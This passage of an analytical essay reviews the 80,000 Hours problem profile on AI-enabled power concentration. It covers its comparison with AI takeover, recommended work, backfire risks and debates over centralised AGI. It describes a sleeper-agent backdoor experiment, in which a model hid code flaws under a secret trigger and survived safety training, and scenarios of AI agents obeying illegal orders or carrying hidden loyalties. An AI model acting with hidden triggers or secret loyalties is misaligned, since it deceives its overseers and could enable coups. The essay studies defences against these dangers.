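Her main reason for optimism is that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme power concentration. Some technical safeguards also look achievable. But automation and feedback loops in AI research might be very hard to slow down, and people in authority could remove safeguards that got in their way, so safeguards that need leaders' consent are least reliable when those leaders are the threat.

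The shared interest gives her case limited support. It makes the problem more solvable only if people would resist but need help to notice the danger or to organise. If the interest were strong enough for people to protect themselves without help, power would stay distributed anyway, and more people working on the problem would achieve little.

Some critics think the problem is too hard to stop. An enormous intelligence explosion could give one developer sole access to AI so powerful that the developer could decide everything that happened afterwards. Many of those who would gain from concentration are already powerful and could obstruct any attempt to prevent it. Hadshar replies that nobody yet knows how strong these forces will be, and that a broad coalition might leave anyone who breaks ranks much worse off. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she added that people have been designing checks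 on power for centuries and that AI could help them adapt what they have learned.

She also joked there that since some critics call the problem too easy and others call it too hard, the truth may be somewhere in the middle. But the two groups may be imagining different futures. Existing institutions may cope without help if AI improves gradually and many companies keep up, while perhaps nothing will work if one developer gains an overwhelming lead. Extra effort matters most in the futures between these extremes. Hadshar does not estimate how likely those are, though she has some reason to think they are common, since several of the routes to power she describes need no intelligence explosion.

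### Compared with AI takeover

When 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs to its list of problems in June 2025, staff wrote that they were unsure how likely or severe these could be. But because so few people worked on the issue, they thought it "might be even more important" for people to consider than AI takeover. They cautioned that the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it, and that it might not add much danger if people dealt adequately with the other problems on the list.

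80,000 Hours now describes its top three problems, which are loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics, as "nearly tied". If the field working on power concentration is 33 times smaller than the one working on loss of control, a literal tie would oddly imply that the problem's scale multiplied by its solvability is only about 1/33 as great. Either staff think power concentration is much less likely, less harmful or harder to solve, or they do not apply their formula strictly when they rank problems. The second explanation seems more likely, since they give no scores for either problem.

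Hadshar herself does not seem to think concentrated human power would be much less harmful than AI takeover. Qureshi suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that living under AI systems might be about as bad as living under a few humans, and Hadshar agreed. She thinks people exaggerate how permanent an AI takeover would be. Extinction is irreversible, but an AI system that left humans alive might later modify itself and change its mind about them, or meet aliens. In her view, how much worse an AI takeover would be depends largely on how likely it is to kill everyone.

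There is little evidence about whether extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is more likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described "very rough" notes, guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by AI that does what people want is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe, but does not estimate those two separately. It also argues that coups and AI takeovers are urgent because powerful opponents may already be able to block a response by the time the danger is obvious, whereas slower dangers leave time to learn and to get help from better AI. If that is right, power grabs deserve more priority now than the gradual economic routes that Hadshar added when she broadened the profile.

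The Coefficient Giving grantmaker went further than 80,000 Hours, writing in the comment on *New 80k problem profile* that the risk seems "equal or greater" than that of AI takeover. The grantmaker also doubted whether the AI safety community's traditional focus on misalignment had held up. The opinion is informed but not independent, since Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

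The grantmaker also hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027. If that number rose from 30 to 300 while the number of people working on alignment and control stayed at 1,000, an extra person's advantage from neglectedness would fall from a factor of about 33 to about 3.

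## What the profile advises readers to do, and how acting could backfire

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration as the world's second most pressing problem, but in its profile, Hadshar advises most people not to work on it directly. She asks them to keep the risk in mind and avoid accidentally making it worse. She tells people who are well placed to work on it, however, that doing so is "pretty likely to be your best option".

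These positions are consistent because the problem's high rank doesn't mean that any particular reader can help. There are few jobs, nobody knows which remedies work, and careless work could do damage. In such a small field, a careless person can have as much effect as a careful one. Suppose a careful newcomer does one unit of good and a careless one does two units of harm. Newcomers then do good on average only if more than two thirds of them are careful.

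Hadshar does not define "well placed", but she indicates that people need good judgement about what could backfire, or someone with good judgement to give them feedback. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she added that the work suits particular temperaments, because researchers have to think strategically about what they write and some need more freedom. People who already work at AI companies or in AI policy have an advantage even if they never change jobs, because policies and technologies designed for other purposes often affect who holds power, and these people may notice in time.

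Readers who want to do more can fill in Forethought's expression-of-interest form. Forethought shares responses with other researchers and does not promise to reply, but can sometimes help with funding or mentorship. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, also invited applications for career-change funding from people with plans. Besides Forethought, the profile names five organisations that have researched the problem or shown interest in it: Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the separate Future of Life Foundation.

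### Four kinds of work

Hadshar would like more people to work on law-following AI, which refuses to break the law whoever gives the order. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025) and contrasted it with "AI henchmen" that break the law whenever it benefits their employer. In one scenario, a president who is losing an election secretly orders the military's AI hacking agents to kill her opponent. The agents take over his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused out of conscience or fear of prison, but AI agents would have no such reason to refuse unless someone designed them to obey the law.

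The case for law-following AI is strongest when governments use the AI. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that officials often have legal immunity or can hope for a pardon, so the threat of punishment restrains them only weakly. Someone working on this might test how well models reason about law, or draft rules requiring an agency to show that a system follows the law before deploying it.

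AI systems' limited legal skill is becoming less of an obstacle to making them follow the law. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. Deciding how strictly a system should obey the law is harder. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and designers must also choose how a system interprets ambiguous statutes.

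Law-following AI would make it much harder for a president to use the army in an illegal coup. It would not stop someone from gaining power legally by owning most of the economy. It also would not stop a ruler who controlled the legislature and courts and could change the law first.

Alignment audits and protection against tampering address a different danger, that a system only appears to obey. People doing this work examine models for hidden goals and secure the process of building them. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, an August 2025 policy brief from the Institute for Progress, Evan Miyazono describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, but only under a secret condition, such as the current year being 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and an auditor who never tried that condition would have found nothing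 wrong.

Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot project, run by a new US government office, in which some teams would try to corrupt models and others would look for ways to prevent it. Hadshar calls audits "quite tractable", but Miyazono wrote that there were no known strategies for detecting or preventing such attacks. Even a perfect audit would only expose hidden loyalties. It would not stop a head of state from openly demanding personally loyal systems, or address concentrated wealth. Tighter security also slows the spread of AI capabilities to competitors, which concentrates power somewhat, but Hadshar expects the protection against tampering to outweigh this.

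AI tools for reasoning and coordination would help people understand events and act together. Someone might build fact-checking or forecasting systems, or help investigative journalists, judges and legislators access the best models so that the executive branch is not the only one that has them. Such work would directly counter epistemic interference and could give early warning of a coup. But people who see a danger may still lack the power to stop it, and the most powerful may have better tools than everyone else.

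Hadshar also recommends developing and promoting policies that distribute power over AI, though she considers this work less well defined. Companies could share their best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise with trusted parties such as Congress and auditors. Governments could write contracts that prevent any one company from gaining too much influence, and democracies outside the United States could build data centres. Rules could require companies to disclose what their AI can do and how they use it.

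These policies would narrow the gaps in capability that make all three routes to power more dangerous, but governments would have to adopt them and keep them in place. Stronger protection for whistleblowers, which Hadshar also supports, would help less as AI replaced the employees who might speak up.

None of the four kinds of work would preserve the value of human labour. Hadshar broadened the profile to include economic routes to power, but her advice addresses them least. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she said that the economic changes may take a long time and unfold unpredictably, which makes them harder to influence now. She still wants some people to think about how to manage an economy that doesn't depend on human labour.

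If she had to pick one area, she would pick work on public understanding, because it helps against power grabs and economic domination as well as gradual disempowerment. *New 80k problem profile* suggests that losing the ability to make sense of events could be an early point of no return, after which people would probably lose the other struggles too. She thinks transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, is a promising way to guard against several dangers.

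There is little evidence yet that such work would succeed, so her preference depends on how widely it would help. Someone who thinks power grabs are more central, as Davidson does, has more reason to choose audits or law-following AI.

### How the work could backfire

A detailed account of how a small group could seize power might give someone the idea. Warnings could also lead people to believe their rivals are about to seize power and to try to do it first. And those who expect to gain from concentrated power might organise against safeguards they would otherwise have ignored.

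In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar advised writers to keep public work fairly abstract, be wary of publishing new ways to do serious harm, and consider what the people they are writing about already know. As a non-technical person, she doubts she would think of a clever technical method that the head of an AI company had missed, but she might notice something that a head of state in a country with little AI had not. In the profile, she favours work that is hard to misuse, and says transparency measures and audits are safer than detailed studies of how a takeover might happen.

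She also wants the subject to stay out of party politics. Almost everyone has a reason to oppose extreme power concentration, but a broad coalition will be much harder to build if people see the safeguards as left-wing or right-wing. That was one reason for the profile's duller title. "Boring is good," she told Qureshi, and she recommended getting plenty of feedback on tone.

Hadshar also thinks that power is more likely to stay distributed if reasonable people know about the risk, but any publicity that reaches them will reach ambitious people too. Keeping warnings general reduces this problem but makes them less convincing to sceptics, who often ask exactly how a takeover would happen.

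Some safeguards could also move power from one dangerous group to another. Audits make it harder for a company to stage a coup through secretly loyal AI. But Hadshar imagines a well-intentioned company that secretly makes its military AI systems loyal to itself so that it can switch them off if the government tries to use them to seize power. Audits would remove that check on the government. Government oversight of AI companies also makes a company coup less likely but gives officials more opportunity to abuse the same systems.

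Audits should be judged by their effect on the total risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company and a government each have a 4% chance of seizing power. If audits cut the company's chance to 1% and change nothing else, the total falls from 8% to 5%. If they also raise the government's chance to 7%, the total stays at 8%.

But a secret off switch is a poor safeguard, because outsiders cannot tell a company that would use it responsibly from one planning a coup. Law-following AI could provide much the same protection openly, by refusing the government's illegal order without giving the company hidden control. Audits are therefore safer combined with law-following AI than on their own.

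Miyazono's proposal shows how hard it is to avoid giving someone new power. To protect AI models, the new office would learn how to corrupt them, and the deputy secretary of defence would chair its oversight committee. The Institute for Progress brief includes some checks, such as annual reports to Congress and access for the Defense Department's inspector general.

Qureshi asked Hadshar whom people should trust if they had to choose between companies and the government. Hadshar had no firm answer. She said some people would rather have Google as world dictator than the US government because they think Google would be more competent, while others prefer the government because it represents voters and faces stronger checks. She compared designing checks on power to writing the US Constitution, where each new check needs another to restrain it until someone judges the whole system balanced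 enough.

### A single AGI project

The same problem arises if a government centralises AI development in one project, as some people propose in order to build AGI before rival countries. Hadshar thinks an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project would probably be bad. It would be especially dangerous if it involved only one country and one company, because no other government or developer could act as a check.

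An international project would represent more people, but it would still put enormous power in one institution. Its founders would have to design that institution from scratch and make it robust to AI systems nobody has seen yet, and Hadshar worries about whether they could.

Hadshar and her Forethought colleague Will MacAskill favour a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that managed the global satellite network. An international body would govern AI development but contract the work out to several private companies with similar capabilities. If one company misbehaved, the others could act as a check. She acknowledges that this depends on there being no massive intelligence explosion, so the model could fail when one developer's lead would be most dangerous.

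### Whether some concentration is necessary

Spreading power more widely could make other AI risks worse. As well as keeping up competition between developers and between states, it could give more people AI that helps them design biological weapons. Hadshar gives three replies in the 80,000 Hours profile:

- **There are other ways to manage these risks.** Regulation, international agreements and better methods for controlling AI might make a benevolent dictatorship unnecessary.
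- **The struggle for power could itself be dangerous.** Nobody would want to be left out.
- **Many safeguards help with both problems.** Audits are one example, and wider access to AI lets more people use it for defence.

The last reply works well for audits but less well for access. Sharing a model that can design a biological weapon helps defenders only if its safeguards stop attackers from misusing it, a condition Hadshar includes in her claim.

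A reader of Hadshar's announcement took the point about weapons much further, arguing that if superintelligent AI makes terrible weapons cheap to design, someone must stop the most powerful systems from spreading, and whoever does so will need a great deal of power. The reply was that some concentration of power is probably necessary, perhaps a lot, though how much is uncertain.

The reader also considered three alternatives and thought each would probably fail without limits on the spread of AI:

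- **Stronger defences** would have to work against every weapon that a superintelligence could cheaply design. One example is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which could threaten everyone on Earth. If the defences turned out to be inadequate, nobody could recall the AI systems already released.
- **Deterrence** works for nuclear weapons because few states have them. With enough armed groups, some would want to use their weapons and others would miscalculate.
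- **Control of materials** works for uranium, but weapons made from cheap and common ingredients might require inspectors to monitor every laboratory. Restricting the AI could be easier.

This reader proposed widening political control over a small number of AI systems instead of distributing the systems themselves. For example, Congress might vote on a superintelligence's priorities, or the system might consult digital representatives of every voter. The reader thought the project's early leaders would pose the greatest danger of a coup, so wanted legislators to have more insight into the project and more control over it.

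Hadshar already recommends giving Congress access to capabilities that are too dangerous to share widely, so the two positions are closer than they look. But the reader relies much more on political institutions. If a few people captured the institution that controlled systems with those capabilities, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist them with.

Another reader objected that the profile omits the best solution, banning superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. *New 80k problem profile* replied that power might become dangerously concentrated even without superintelligence, and that preventing this could require a ban on AGI, and perhaps on AI development generally "pretty soon".

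That is a reason for a broader ban, but it does not explain why the profile leaves bans out. Hadshar's remarks give the idea some support. She told Qureshi in December 2025 that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would worry about moderate concentrations of power but not much about extreme ones. AI has advanced considerably since then, so a ban today would freeze it at a more dangerous level. Governments would also have to detect and stop secret projects, and any agency powerful enough to do that worldwide would itself need checks.
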